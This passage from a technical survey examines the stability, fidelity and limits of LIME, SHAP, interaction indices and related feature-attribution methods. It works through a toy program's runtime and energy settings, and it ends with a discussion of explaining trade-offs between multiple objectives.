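The simplest way to reduce random variation is to sample more instances, but the proven bounds on how many LIME needs grow quickly. The bound in *What does LIME really see in images?* grows with the seventh power of the number of patches, and *GLIME*'s bound grows at least sixteenfold with each added feature. But these are worst cases, and in the toy program with a wide kernel, the standard error stays at $15/\sqrt{n}$ as idle settings are added, as long as $n$ is much larger than the number of idle settings.

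Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, use a statistical test to decide how many instances LIME needs for a stable explanation. This helps with features such as A and B, whose true coefficients differ, but it can't order two settings that both have no effect, so a user who asks for ten features will still get an arbitrary list. For KernelSHAP, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) proposes never drawing the same coalition twice, so that the sampling error falls to zero once every coalition has been drawn.

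Visani and colleagues found that wider kernels gave more stable coefficients but a poorer fit to the model. OptiLIME therefore searches for the widest kernel that meets the user's target for the fit, such as an R² of 0.9. In one example it tried 60 widths. The method usefully makes a hidden choice explicit, but the trade-off doesn't always hold. Without the ridge penalty, narrowing the toy program's kernel from very wide to 0.5 improves the fit and also cuts C's standard error from 0.21 to 0.04, because most of the weight then falls on configurations that a weighted sum can match. An explanation with a good overall fit can also fit poorly at the instance itself, as in the earlier example with an R² of 0.86.

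*DLIME* (2019) removes the randomness, so the same instance always gets the same explanation. It divides the training data into clusters of similar rows, finds the cluster that best matches the instance, and fits the surrogate to the rows in that cluster. Visani and colleagues object that the surrogate may be a bad approximation where there are few training rows.

Another approach keeps the randomness and reports its size. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) introduces BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each attribution a range that has, for example, a 95% chance of containing the true value. They also estimate how many more queries a narrower range would need. With 100 instances, C's range in the toy program would extend about 3 on either side of its estimate and would usually include zero, so a careful reader would ignore C. With 50 idle settings, two or three of the ranges would probably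 exclude zero by chance.

These ranges cover only sampling error. With 5,000 instances and a wide kernel, A's range would be roughly −35.4 to −34.6. That range is correct for the wide kernel, but it doesn't show that a narrow kernel would produce −50.

### Stable and wrong

Burger treats stability and fidelity as separate properties, and an explanation can be stable without being faithful. As Patel puts it, "An explainer that returned a constant vector would be perfectly stable."

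In Hwang and colleagues' tests, a *k*-means summary of the background data made SHAP much more consistent between runs. But for a decision tree trained on the large credit data set, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full background in 89% of comparisons. The figure was 6% with randomly chosen rows. The summary changes what SHAP computes, and rerunning SHAP with the same kind of summary wouldn't reveal that.

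Removing LIME's randomness carries a similar risk. Suppose the model is the toy program's true formula, but in the cluster DLIME selects, A and C are always both on or both off. If the cluster's four remaining combinations are equally common, the data show that A and C together save 35, but not which is responsible. A standard fit with a small penalty on large coefficients would split the credit evenly. An engineer who ran the explanation ten times to check it would see C credited with about −17.5 every time.

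## What one number per feature leaves out

Even an exact and stable attribution can hide what a feature does. In the toy program, switching A on saves 20 with B off and 50 with B on. SHAP averages the two and assigns A −35, although switching A on never saves 35.

Many other programs would get the same list. With everything off as the reference, all four of these have attributions of −35 for A, −25 for B and 0 for C:

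| Formula for runtime | Only A on | Only B on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − 35A − 25B | 65 | 75 | 40 |
| 100 − 20A − 10B − 30AB (the toy program) | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| 100 + 10B − 70AB | 100 | 110 | 40 |
| 100 − 45A − 35B + 20AB | 55 | 65 | 40 |

An engineer who has to switch A off may want to know whether B is still worth having. On its own, B saves 25 in the first program, 10 in the second and 35 in the last, but it slows the third down. The SHAP list is the same for all of these programs because it depends on the runtimes of A alone and B alone only through their difference, which is −10 in every row.

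### Separating out the joint effect

An *interaction index* measures what two features do together beyond what each does separately. For A and B, it starts from this quantity:

$$\Delta_{AB}(T) = v(T \cup \{A,B\}) - v(T \cup \{A\}) - v(T \cup \{B\}) + v(T)$$

$T$ is any coalition that contains neither A nor B. In the toy program, the empty coalition gives 40 − 80 − 90 + 100 = −30, and the coalition containing only C also gives −30. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average over all such coalitions, so it is −30 for A and B. It is 0 for A with C and for B with C.

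SHAP has already given half of the −30 to A and half to B. A pairwise explanation takes those halves back and lists the joint effect separately:

| | A | B | C | A with B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −35 | −25 | 0 | – | −60 |
| Pairwise explanation | −20 | −10 | 0 | −30 | −60 |

The second row contains the program's whole formula, so an engineer could use it to work out all eight runtimes. It would also distinguish the four programs in the first table.

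Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) present *shapiq*, a Python package that computes such explanations for pairs, triples or larger groups of features. They call a positive interaction synergy and a negative one redundancy. An engineer explaining a runtime, where lower is better, would have to reverse those labels.

The package offers several indices, which agree on the toy program but can differ when an interaction involves more features than the explanation allows. Suppose the program saves 30 only when A, B and C are all on, and the user asks for no interactions larger than pairs. The Shapley Taylor index gives each pair −10 and each single setting 0. The package's suggested default, k-SII, gives each pair −15 and each single setting +5, as if every setting slowed the program on its own. Both explanations add up to −30, but neither shows that the saving requires all three settings.

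Muschalik and colleagues measured how well explanations of different sizes reproduced the model's output across coalitions. In their machine-learning examples, pairwise explanations were much more faithful than SHAP, though models dominated by larger interactions needed explanations with terms for larger groups. An explanation with a term for every possible group reproduces the output exactly.

The number of terms grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 45 pairs and 120 triples. The software-tuning task has 88 features, which form 3,828 pairs and 109,736 triples, so a full pairwise explanation would contain 3,916 numbers. Muschalik and colleagues warn that so much information could overload users and lead them to misread the explanation. They provide network diagrams and bar charts but say that larger interactions are hard to display and that wider use may first require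 tests with people. Showing only the largest terms makes the explanation readable but again leaves part of the prediction unexplained.

The other drawback is the amount of computation required. Muschalik and colleagues calculated exact values by listing every coalition for problems with up to 16 features, which takes up to 65,536 evaluations. Their package has a faster exact method for tree models, but larger problems with other models need sampling. No single sampling method was best across their 100 benchmark problems. Regression methods like KernelSHAP did best at explaining individual predictions, while methods that group coalitions by size did best at valuing training data.

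### The impossibility theorems

The four programs with identical attributions are a small example of a general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) conclude that, without further assumptions, a user who relies on an attribution to infer the model's behaviour near the instance may do no better than guess.

Their main theorem covers methods that satisfy *completeness* and *linearity*. Completeness is another name for efficiency, the exact-sum property described earlier. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the prediction.

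The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the instance, and some background values lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. Second, the family of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

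Under these assumptions, for any attribution and any local behaviour, there is a model that has both. For example, suppose a program's runtime depends only on its cache size. At the current size the runtime is 40, and the average over the background data is 60, so completeness requires an attribution of −20. A slightly larger cache could shorten the run in one such model and lengthen it in another. Both models can have an average of 60, because the average also depends on cache sizes far from the current one. The attribution of −20 is correct for both, so the user can't tell from it whether to add cache.

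Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a hypothesis test. A user looks at the attribution and decides between two descriptions of the local behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each in the worst case over all models that fit the description. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

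$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip achieves ½ + ½. The result applies when we ask whether the model responds to small changes in a feature, whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the model uses something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity, which SHAP satisfies, guarantee little about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, isn't quite accurate.

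A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem arises, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case, using models of the form $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. They state that at $x = 1$, the attribution and the model's slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. The conditions they list don't quite guarantee this. If $n$ is 2 and every background value is 0.9, the conditions hold, but the signs differ less than 1% of the time. The result does hold if the background values average zero.

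They also ran experiments on five tables of data and three sets of images, training ten neural networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods that use the model's gradient (its slope at the instance) sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

Some of SHAP's failure comes from how the experiment interpreted its values. To decide whether raising a feature would raise the output, Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether the attribution was above a threshold. This rule can fail even for a linear model. If more income always raises a credit score, an applicant with a below-average income still gets a negative attribution for income. Dividing that attribution by the applicant's income minus the average would give the correct direction. Bilodeau and colleagues cite published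 work that uses attributions the way they did, so the experiment tests a real practice. The LIME result also needs care, because the experiment drew LIME's instances from a small region around each point, whereas the LIME package by default samples tabular data across its whole range.

Several ways to get reliable answers remain despite the theorem. Most attribution methods work for linear models, and gradients work for small enough changes. A user can also query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries would detect an effect of a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time without false alarms, if the model's output can't change too abruptly. In the toy program, one extra query is enough to find that switching A off in the current configuration raises the runtime from 40 to 90.

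### Features that can't change the prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva's *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses logic to criticise SHAP. It compares SHAP values with the minimal explanations from the previous section, which guarantee a prediction without any unnecessary features. A feature is *relevant* if it appears in at least one minimal explanation and *irrelevant* otherwise. Exact SHAP values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

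In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) give an example with four on/off features. The features have no names, but their truth table matches a burglar alarm that sounds when its main switch is on and exactly one of its three sensors has triggered. Suppose the switch is on, the sensors are quiet, and the alarm is silent. The three quiet sensors guarantee silence whether the switch is on or off, so the sensors are relevant and the switch is irrelevant. Yet with all 16 combinations equally common, SHAP gives the switch an attribution of 0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.12 it gives each sensor.

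These values make sense as a comparison with the average. The alarm sounds in 3 of the 16 combinations, and in 3 of the 8 where the switch is on. Having the switch on therefore makes an alarm more likely than average, and each quiet sensor makes one less likely overall. Marques-Silva and Huang reject a defence based on the signs, because moving the switch would make no difference here. Their objection is serious for anyone who ranks features by the size of their attributions, as SHAP's users often do, because the switch would rank first even though it plays no part in keeping the alarm silent.

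They then checked every function of four on/off features, except the two that always return the same answer. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one instance. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one instance. Each function has 16 instances, and the rates across all instances are lower, at about 10% and 0.16%. Most of these functions don't resemble models a company would train, so none of the percentages measures how often the problem occurs in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the criticism to functions with any number of on/off features.

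Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, reduce the problem to two features. With numbers that fit a program's runtime, their example looks like this:

| A | B | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 100 |
| off | on | 20 |
| on | off | 40 |
| on | on | 40 |

With the last row as the instance and all four rows as the background data, the average runtime is 50. Switching B off would change nothing, while switching A off would halve the runtime. Yet SHAP gives A 0 and B −10. If A comes first in the order, it lowers the expected runtime from 50 to 40, and if it comes after B, it raises the expected runtime from 30 to 40, so A's two contributions cancel. Changing the reference to everything off doesn't solve the problem, because A then gets −20 and B gets −40. With the average as the reference, the interaction index for A and B is +20, which would at least have shown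 the user that A affects the runtime.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with numerical features and a continuous output whose rate of change has a fixed limit. SHAP gives zero to the only relevant feature in this model, so the problem isn't limited to models with on/off features and a handful of outputs, which one could object are artificial.

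Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence of SHAP based on its record. Researchers have used it in published discoveries in science, engineering and business, and the 2017 SHAP paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity", and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of work that relied on SHAP. The reply is fair, but their counterexamples don't show that those conclusions are wrong. Many studies use SHAP to find promising variables and then test them in other ways, and a misleading ranking does less harm in such studies than in a decision about one person.

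### Corrected scores

The same group later proposed keeping Shapley's rule and changing the payoff. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, define several new payoffs, of which the main one is

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the values of the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this payoff, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the alarm example, each sensor gets ⅓ and the switch gets 0. In the two-feature example, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

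In the original toy program, a runtime of exactly 40 requires both A and B, so each gets a corrected score of ½. These scores also don't show that A saves more time than B, or that either setting saves time at all. For numerical outputs, the user has to choose how far an output can be from the prediction and still count as the same. If the tolerance is 45, A alone is sufficient and gets 1, while B gets 0. If it is 55, either setting is sufficient, and each gets ½ again.

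The scores can also be harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that calculating them is NP-hard (so probably impossible to do quickly in every case) for a class of logic circuits that allows fast exact calculation of ordinary SHAP values. Their program nuSHAP, which Marques-Silva and colleagues describe in *The Explanation Game*, avoids this difficulty by drawing random orders of features and checking the guarantees against a sample of instances instead of every possible input. This is fast, but a guarantee that holds in the sample might fail in a larger one. For example, a feature may look sufficient on its own only because few sampled instances share its exact value.

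Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 data sets, using the same samples for both. A score of 1 means that the two methods ranked the top features identically, and 0 means that they had no top features in common. The average score was 0.84 on a small data set of iris flowers, 0.37 on the Adult census data and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the methods, which is too strong for the iris data but reasonable for most of the larger data sets. The comparison shows that the two methods measure different things, but not which one helps people more. On the digit images, nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds and SHAP took 281, though SHAP was faster on the smallest data sets.

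A less demanding correction, sSHAP, leaves the SHAP software unchanged and replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction matches the original and 0 if it doesn't. Létoffé and colleagues tested it in 2024 on six small trees from their earlier criticism. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 instances, and sSHAP did so in none. But sSHAP wouldn't help with the alarm, which already has only two outputs. Swapping them reverses the signs of the attributions, but the switch still ranks highest.

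Other researchers have taken up the criticism. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which is mainly about explaining answers to database queries, suggests further measures derived from the Shapley value that might avoid SHAP's theoretical drawbacks.

### Groups, rules, regions and ranges

Some alternatives give up the list of separate contributions altogether. For the toy program's runtime of 40, with all eight combinations equally common where a method needs data, they would give these explanations:

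| Kind of explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| SHAP with A and B as one group | A and B together −60, C 0 |
| Anchors, a rule | if A and B are both on, the runtime is below 50 |
| R-LOCO, importance within a region | A 625, B 400, C 0 |
| Contextual Importance, a share of the output's range | A 0.83, B 0.67, C 0 |

Grouping treats several features as one player. Grouping A with B gives −60, which differs from the interaction index of −30 because it includes what A and B save separately and what they save only together. Grouping also reduces computation, since 88 features in ten groups have only 1,024 coalitions. It fixes the problem in the earlier example, where splitting A into two columns moved B to the top of the list. But features that interact have to be in the same group. If the user had grouped A with C, that group would get −35 and B would get −25, which would again hide the joint effect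 of A and B.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a theoretical case for attributing predictions to groups of features. It proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem needs a richer family of models. It also proves a positive result for grouped attributions. Its method is a neural network that learns the groups during training, so it doesn't explain existing models.

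In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, introduced Anchors, a method that searches for a short rule that almost always keeps the prediction the same, for example in 95% of the generated instances that satisfy the rule. In the toy program, "A is on" isn't enough to keep the runtime below 50, because half of the configurations with A on take 80. Adding "B is on" makes the rule correct every time. Unlike a LIME coefficient, the rule makes clear where it applies, which here is a quarter of the configurations. In Ribeiro and colleagues' user study, people predicted a model's behaviour on new instances more precisely and with less effort using Anchors than using linear explanations.

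The rule doesn't show how much each setting saves, and a numerical output needs a cut-off, such as 50, to define which predictions count as the same. Anchors also estimates the accuracy of its rules from samples, so its rules, unlike those from minimal explanations, may have exceptions, as Marques-Silva and Huang point out.

The regional method is Amoukou and Brunel's R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates). It trains one model with all the features and, for each feature, another model without it. For every instance, it records how much worse the prediction gets when each feature is missing. It then groups instances with similar records and reports each group's average. The table assumes four regions, one for each combination of A and B, and measures the loss as squared error. Without A, the best prediction when B is on is 65, which is 25 away from 40, so A gets 25² = 625.

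In the earlier example where A switches between two algorithms, SHAP gave C −5 even though C had no effect on the run. R-LOCO with two regions would separate the runs with A on from those with A off and give C zero in the first region. Amoukou and Brunel present this as more faithful than SHAP or LIME, and in that example it is. But R-LOCO needs the true outcomes and one extra model per feature, and it gives every run in a region the same explanation. The 625 also doesn't show whether A speeds the program up or slows it down. If A and C always matched in the data, leaving out either one wouldn't increase the prediction error, so both would get zero.

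Contextual Importance and Utility, which Kary Främling developed in the 1990s, varies one feature across its range and keeps the others at their current values. With B on, switching A moves the runtime between 40 and 90. The runtime can vary between 40 and 100 overall, so A's importance is 50/60, or 0.83. With B off, A's importance would be only 20/60. A second number, utility, shows where the current value falls between the worst and best in the feature's range. A and B both have a utility of 1 because "on" gives the lowest runtime. For numerical features, the method has to search for the highest and lowest outputs, and the search can generate impossible instances.

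In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (2021), Knapič, Malhi and colleagues, including Främling, compared Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and SHAP on images of the digestive tract. They showed explanations to three groups of 20 people without medical backgrounds and found that Contextual Importance and Utility supported the participants' decisions better than LIME or SHAP.

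Varying one feature at a time can also miss the effect of features that duplicate each other. In the previous section's example, ten settings each trigger the same shortcut. Switching off one changes nothing, so each has a Contextual Importance of zero, although SHAP gives each −6. Contextual Importance can also be calculated by varying several features together, and it is 1 for all ten, but the user would have to know which ten to choose.

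## Explaining one goal when several matter

The previous section covered only the toy program's runtime, but the engineer also pays for the energy it uses. With everything off as the reference, SHAP attributes −35 to A and −25 to B for runtime, and +30 to A and −10 to B for energy. B therefore helps with both goals, while A improves runtime but increases energy use.

LIME and SHAP explain each goal separately because each method works on one number at a time. LIME fits its surrogate to one output, and SHAP divides up one payoff. If the payoff is a pair, such as a runtime of 80 and an energy use of 80, SHAP's subtractions give each feature a pair of attributions, the same two it would get if runtime and energy use were explained separately.

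### Why SHAP keeps the outputs apart

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that no rule can keep SHAP's four axioms and still let the outputs influence each other's attributions.

If a program's runtime never changes and its energy changes only when A and B are both on, the dummy axiom gives C zero for both goals. Symmetry gives A and B the same runtime entry, and efficiency requires those two entries to add up to zero because runtime didn't change. Both must therefore be zero, so energy doesn't affect the runtime entries. Any pattern of payoffs is a weighted sum of simple cases like this one, so linearity extends the result to every program.

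In an experiment on 15,931 biomedical samples, Biccari and colleagues predicted age, sex and a metabolic risk score from 75 measurements. One joint model can take less computation to train and run than three separate ones, but SHAP still produces three lists of feature attributions for it. The theorem allows joint explanations only if they give up at least one axiom or apply the axioms to something other than the original outputs.

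The same issue arises with classifiers because each class has its own output. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* that explaining each class separately ignores how the probabilities relate to each other. Suppose a feature lowers one class's probability from 50% to 49.1% and another's from 1% to 0.1%. Ordinary SHAP, applied to the probabilities, attributes a drop of 0.9 points to the feature in both cases, although the second class has become ten times less likely.

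Their alternative, the Shapley composition, gives each feature a set of multipliers, one per class. Suppose the starting prediction gives three diagnoses equal probability, and two features have the multipliers (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Multiplying the values for each diagnosis and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 40%, 20% and 40%. Noé and colleagues prove that this is the only explanation that satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency when multiplying and rescaling replace addition.

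Shapley compositions don't contradict the theorem above, because they amount to ordinary Shapley values for the logarithms of probability ratios. They change the payoff but not the Shapley rule. They also need outputs that are shares of a whole, so they can't combine runtime with energy.

### Adding the lists together

Linearity offers a simple way to combine the two lists. For any two outputs $f$ and $g$ and any weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

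$$\phi_i(\alpha f + \beta g) = \alpha\,\phi_i(f) + \beta\,\phi_i(g)$$

An engineer who values runtime and energy equally can therefore average each setting's two attributions without running SHAP again. A gets (−35 + 30)/2 = −2.5, and B gets (−25 − 10)/2 = −17.5. A had the larger attribution for each goal, but B is now by far the more important setting because A's attributions have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

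The result depends heavily on the weights:

| Weight on runtime | Weight on energy | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +17 | −13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −17.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −28.5 | −23.5 |

A worsens the result most in the first row and improves it most in the last. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on the units. If the runtimes are in seconds, converting them to minutes divides their attributions by 60, and the equal-weight average becomes +14.7 for A and −5.2 for B.

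LIME's coefficients combine in the same way if both surrogates use the same generated instances, weights and features. When the package selects features, it does so separately for each output, so the two surrogates may use different features.

### Distance to ideal

Before choosing weights, the engineer can discard some configurations. One configuration *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. B alone (runtime 90, energy 40) dominates the program with everything off (100 and 50). A with B (40 and 70) dominates A alone (80 and 80). Neither of the remaining two dominates the other, so both are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no available configuration dominates them.

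Both remaining options have B on, so leaving B off has no advantage. The remaining choice is whether to use 30 more energy to cut runtime by 50. Neither SHAP list contains that comparison. The runtime list gives A −35 because its average includes cases with B off, which no longer matter.

To choose between Pareto optimal configurations, the engineer still needs a preference. *Distance to ideal* is one common way to express it as a single score. First, rescale each goal so that its best value is 0 and its worst is 1. Here runtime goes from 40 to 100 and energy from 40 to 80. The ideal is a program with a runtime of 40 and an energy use of 40, which no configuration achieves. The score is the straight-line distance from that ideal:

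$$d = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{runtime} - 40}{60}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{energy} - 40}{40}\right)^2}$$

| Settings on | Rescaled runtime | Rescaled energy | Distance to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1.000 | 0.250 | 1.031 |
| A | 0.667 | 1.000 | 1.202 |
| B | 0.833 | 0.000 | 0.833 |
| A and B | 0.000 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

SHAP can explain this score because it is a single number. Switching A on changes the distance by +0.171 if B is off and by −0.083 if B is on. A's Shapley value is the average of these, +0.044. Switching B on changes the distance by −0.198 if A is off and by −0.452 if A is on, so B's Shapley value is −0.325. The two values add up to −0.281, the total change from 1.031 to 0.750.

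These values can't be calculated from the lists for runtime and energy, because squares and square roots aren't linear. After rescaling, A's attributions are −0.583 for runtime and +0.75 for energy, and B's are −0.417 and −0.25. Putting each pair into the distance formula gives 0.95 for A and 0.49 for B, which reverses their order and loses the signs.

No other formula would work either, because the two SHAP lists don't contain enough information to recover the Shapley values for distance to ideal. The previous section gave another program, with a runtime of 100 − 35A − 25B, that has the same runtime attributions as the toy program. If its energy use is also the same, both of its SHAP lists match the toy program's. Yet its Shapley values for distance to ideal are +0.110 and −0.390, compared with +0.044 and −0.325 for the toy program. The engineer therefore has to calculate the distance first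 and then run SHAP on it.

The rescaling also affects the result. Suppose the engineer includes an old version of the program that uses 120 units of energy when calculating the energy range. The range then becomes 40 to 120, so differences in energy count for half as much as before. The Shapley values become −0.316 for both A and B. A has gone from slightly harmful to as useful as B, although none of the four configurations has changed.

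SHAP can explain a combined goal, but someone must first choose how to combine the goals. SHAP's axioms don't determine that choice, because they apply equally well to a weighted average, a distance to an ideal, or any other score.

### When each goal has its own model

Conflicts like the one over A are common in real software. *VEER* (Peng, Kaltenecker and colleagues, 2021) studied 11 configurable systems, including databases, video encoders, a compiler and a compression tool. Each had between 864 and 86,058 valid configurations and two or three goals, such as runtime, energy use and processor load.

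They started from FLASH, an earlier optimiser that measures a small number of configurations and fits a separate regression tree to each goal. A regression tree is easy to read, so each goal comes with clear advice. For the video encoder VP9, the advice from the two trees was exactly opposite:

| Option | To reduce runtime | To reduce processor load |
|---|---|---|
| columnTiling | on | off |
| goodQuality | on | off |
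| AutoAltRef | off | on |

Peng and colleagues measured this disagreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of the same configurations:

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1. The toy program's rankings for runtime and energy agree on two of the six pairs, so they score −0.33.

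FLASH's trees had a negative τ on six of the 11 systems, with a low of −0.69 for the video encoder x264. On the other five, τ ranged from 0.16 to 0.87. The paper calls disagreement "rampant", which describes the six systems with negative τ better than it does MongoDB (0.73) or the code generator ExaStencils (0.87).

VEER replaces the separate goals with a single ranking. It uses the trained trees to predict every goal for a sample of unmeasured configurations, ranks these from best to worst across all the goals, and fits one new tree to the ranks. This requires no further measurements of the software. VEER compares two configurations with a formula that weighs how much better or worse each one is on every rescaled goal, so it can usually rank one above the other even if neither dominates.

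For the toy program, that formula ranks A and B together first, then B alone, then neither, then A alone. Distance to ideal gives the same order. A tree fitted to these ranks would split on B first and then show that A helps only if B is on. SHAP would give A zero for these ranks, because A improves the rank by one place with B on and worsens it by one place with B off. For distance to ideal, SHAP gave A +0.044. Ranks discard the sizes of the gaps between scores, so two scores that give the same order can have different attributions.

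VEER's rankings have a τ of 1 on every system, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is automatic because VEER produces only one ranking. As a more useful test of whether the single tree still finds good configurations, they measured the average distance from each method's recommendations to the truly best configurations, repeating the experiment 100 times. VEER's median error was lower than FLASH's on four systems, equal on two and higher on five. Most of the gaps were small, but on the database HSQLDB, VEER's error was nearly double FLASH's (0.013 versus 0.007).

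Peng and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the goals. It did about as well as VEER on many of the systems, and on one streaming system it was the best of the four methods tested. But on the compression tool lrzip its error was 0.296, compared with 0.014 for both FLASH and VEER. They suspect that weighted sums fail when the best compromises lie on a non-convex part of the Pareto front (the set of Pareto optimal outcomes). Suppose three configurations have rescaled goals of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), where lower is better. If the weights add up to 1, the third always scores 0.6 and one of the others always scores 0.5 or less, so no weighted sum selects the third. Distance to the ideal point (0, 0) does select it, because its distance is 0.85 and the others' is 1.

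VEER was also up to 1,000 times faster than FLASH when recommending configurations for the largest system. FLASH has to compare candidates with each other to find the undominated ones, while VEER only reads a rank from its tree. The speed-up applies after training, since VEER needs the comparisons to build the ranking.

A single ranking can't remove a real conflict between goals. Peng and colleagues write that VEER is "doomed to fail" when two goals compete strongly, because improving one then worsens the other to the same extent. Yet VEER's error on x264, which had the most negative τ, was the same as FLASH's. A possible reason, they write, is that τ covers all the configurations, and the goals may conflict much less among the few good ones.

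The ranking also has a built-in preference, just as distance to ideal does. Users can change it, for example by making one goal count twice as much as another. But the final tree shows only the combined rank, so an engineer who follows its advice won't see which goal got worse. The study measured clarity by the agreement between rankings and didn't test whether engineers found the single tree easier to use. (EZR, which a later section covers, also fits one small tree to a combined score.)

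### One surrogate for several outputs

Another option is to keep the goals separate but explain them with the same surrogate, as Sokol and Flach (2020) did for classifiers with LIMEtree. LIME explains each class separately, so its explanations may give competing or contradictory evidence. LIMEtree also queries the model near one instance, but it fits a single regression tree whose leaves hold a prediction for every class, so all the classes share the same splits.

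The same kind of tree can explain the toy program's two goals. With all combinations equally common, the best first split is on A:

| Branch | Average runtime | Average energy |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 95 | 45 |
| A on | 60 | 75 |

Even this small tree shows the engineer's trade-off. Splitting each branch again on B gives four leaves, which reproduce the runtime and energy of all eight configurations exactly. Unlike this tree, the one fitted to VEER's ranks split on B first, because B matters more for the recommendation even though A has more effect on the goals themselves.

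Sokol and Flach compared LIMEtree with LIME on images and tables, and ran a pilot study with users. Their tree can also provide counterfactual statements about several classes (see the next section). Class probabilities all use the same scale, so a tree's errors are easy to add up across classes. Runtime and energy use different scales, so the user would have to rescale them, and the scaling could change the tree's splits.

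A shared tree doesn't remove disagreement between goals. Peng and colleagues tried trees with several outputs as one of their baselines, and τ was still negative on the same six systems because the goals conflict.

Separate surrogates can also contradict each other when a known formula links the outputs. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) gives the example of a solver that maximizes $x_1 + x_2$ while keeping $4x_1 + ax_2$ at or below 10. The user wants to know how small changes in $a$, which is normally 4.1, affect the solution. Fitting one linear surrogate to each variable gives $x_1 \approx 0.11a$ and $x_2 \approx 0.59a$. At $a = 4.1$, these surrogates predict a solution where $4x_1 + ax_2$ is about 11.7, which is 17% over the limit.

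This happens because the solver's answer switches suddenly at $a = 4$. The best solution is $x_1 = 2.5$ and $x_2 = 0$ when $a$ is above 4, but uses only $x_2$ when $a$ is below 4. The surrogates are straight lines fitted to values on both sides of the switch, so together they describe a solution the solver would never return.

Otto and colleagues' method, CLEMO, fits all the surrogates together and adds two penalties to LIME's kind of loss. One applies when the predicted total doesn't match the predicted variables, and the other applies when the predicted variables break a constraint. These are penalties instead of strict rules because there may be no set of linear surrogates that satisfies every rule. Compared with separate surrogates, CLEMO changed the losses as follows:

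| Problem | Loss of accuracy | Mismatch with the total | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | almost unchanged | −94% | −61% |
| Knapsack (choosing items within a weight limit) | +10% to +12% | −58% to −67% | more than −99% |
| Vehicle routing | almost unchanged | −5% | −3% |

The results on 40 knapsack instances show a clear gain in consistency for a modest loss of accuracy. The loss is roughly 20% according to the paper's text, but 10–12% when calculated from its table. Otto and colleagues also call the vehicle-routing explanation "significantly more coherent", which is hard to justify with reductions of 5% and 3%.

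CLEMO needs a mathematical description of the problem, so it suits optimisation software better than a typical trained model. It also isn't always necessary, because separately fitted linear surrogates already agree with the total when it is a fixed weighted sum of the variables, for the same reason that an engineer can average two SHAP lists. These surrogates may still break the constraints, as they did in the example.

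### Explaining a choice among trade-offs

The term "multi-objective" can be confusing in this field because it can describe either how an explanation is generated or the problem being explained. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use multi-objective methods to balance several measures of an explanation's quality, but the model being explained may have only one output. In *Towards explainable interactive multiobjective optimization*, Misitano, Afsar and colleagues (2022) distinguish using optimisation to generate explanations from explaining optimisation with several goals. Their method, R-XIMO, does the latter.

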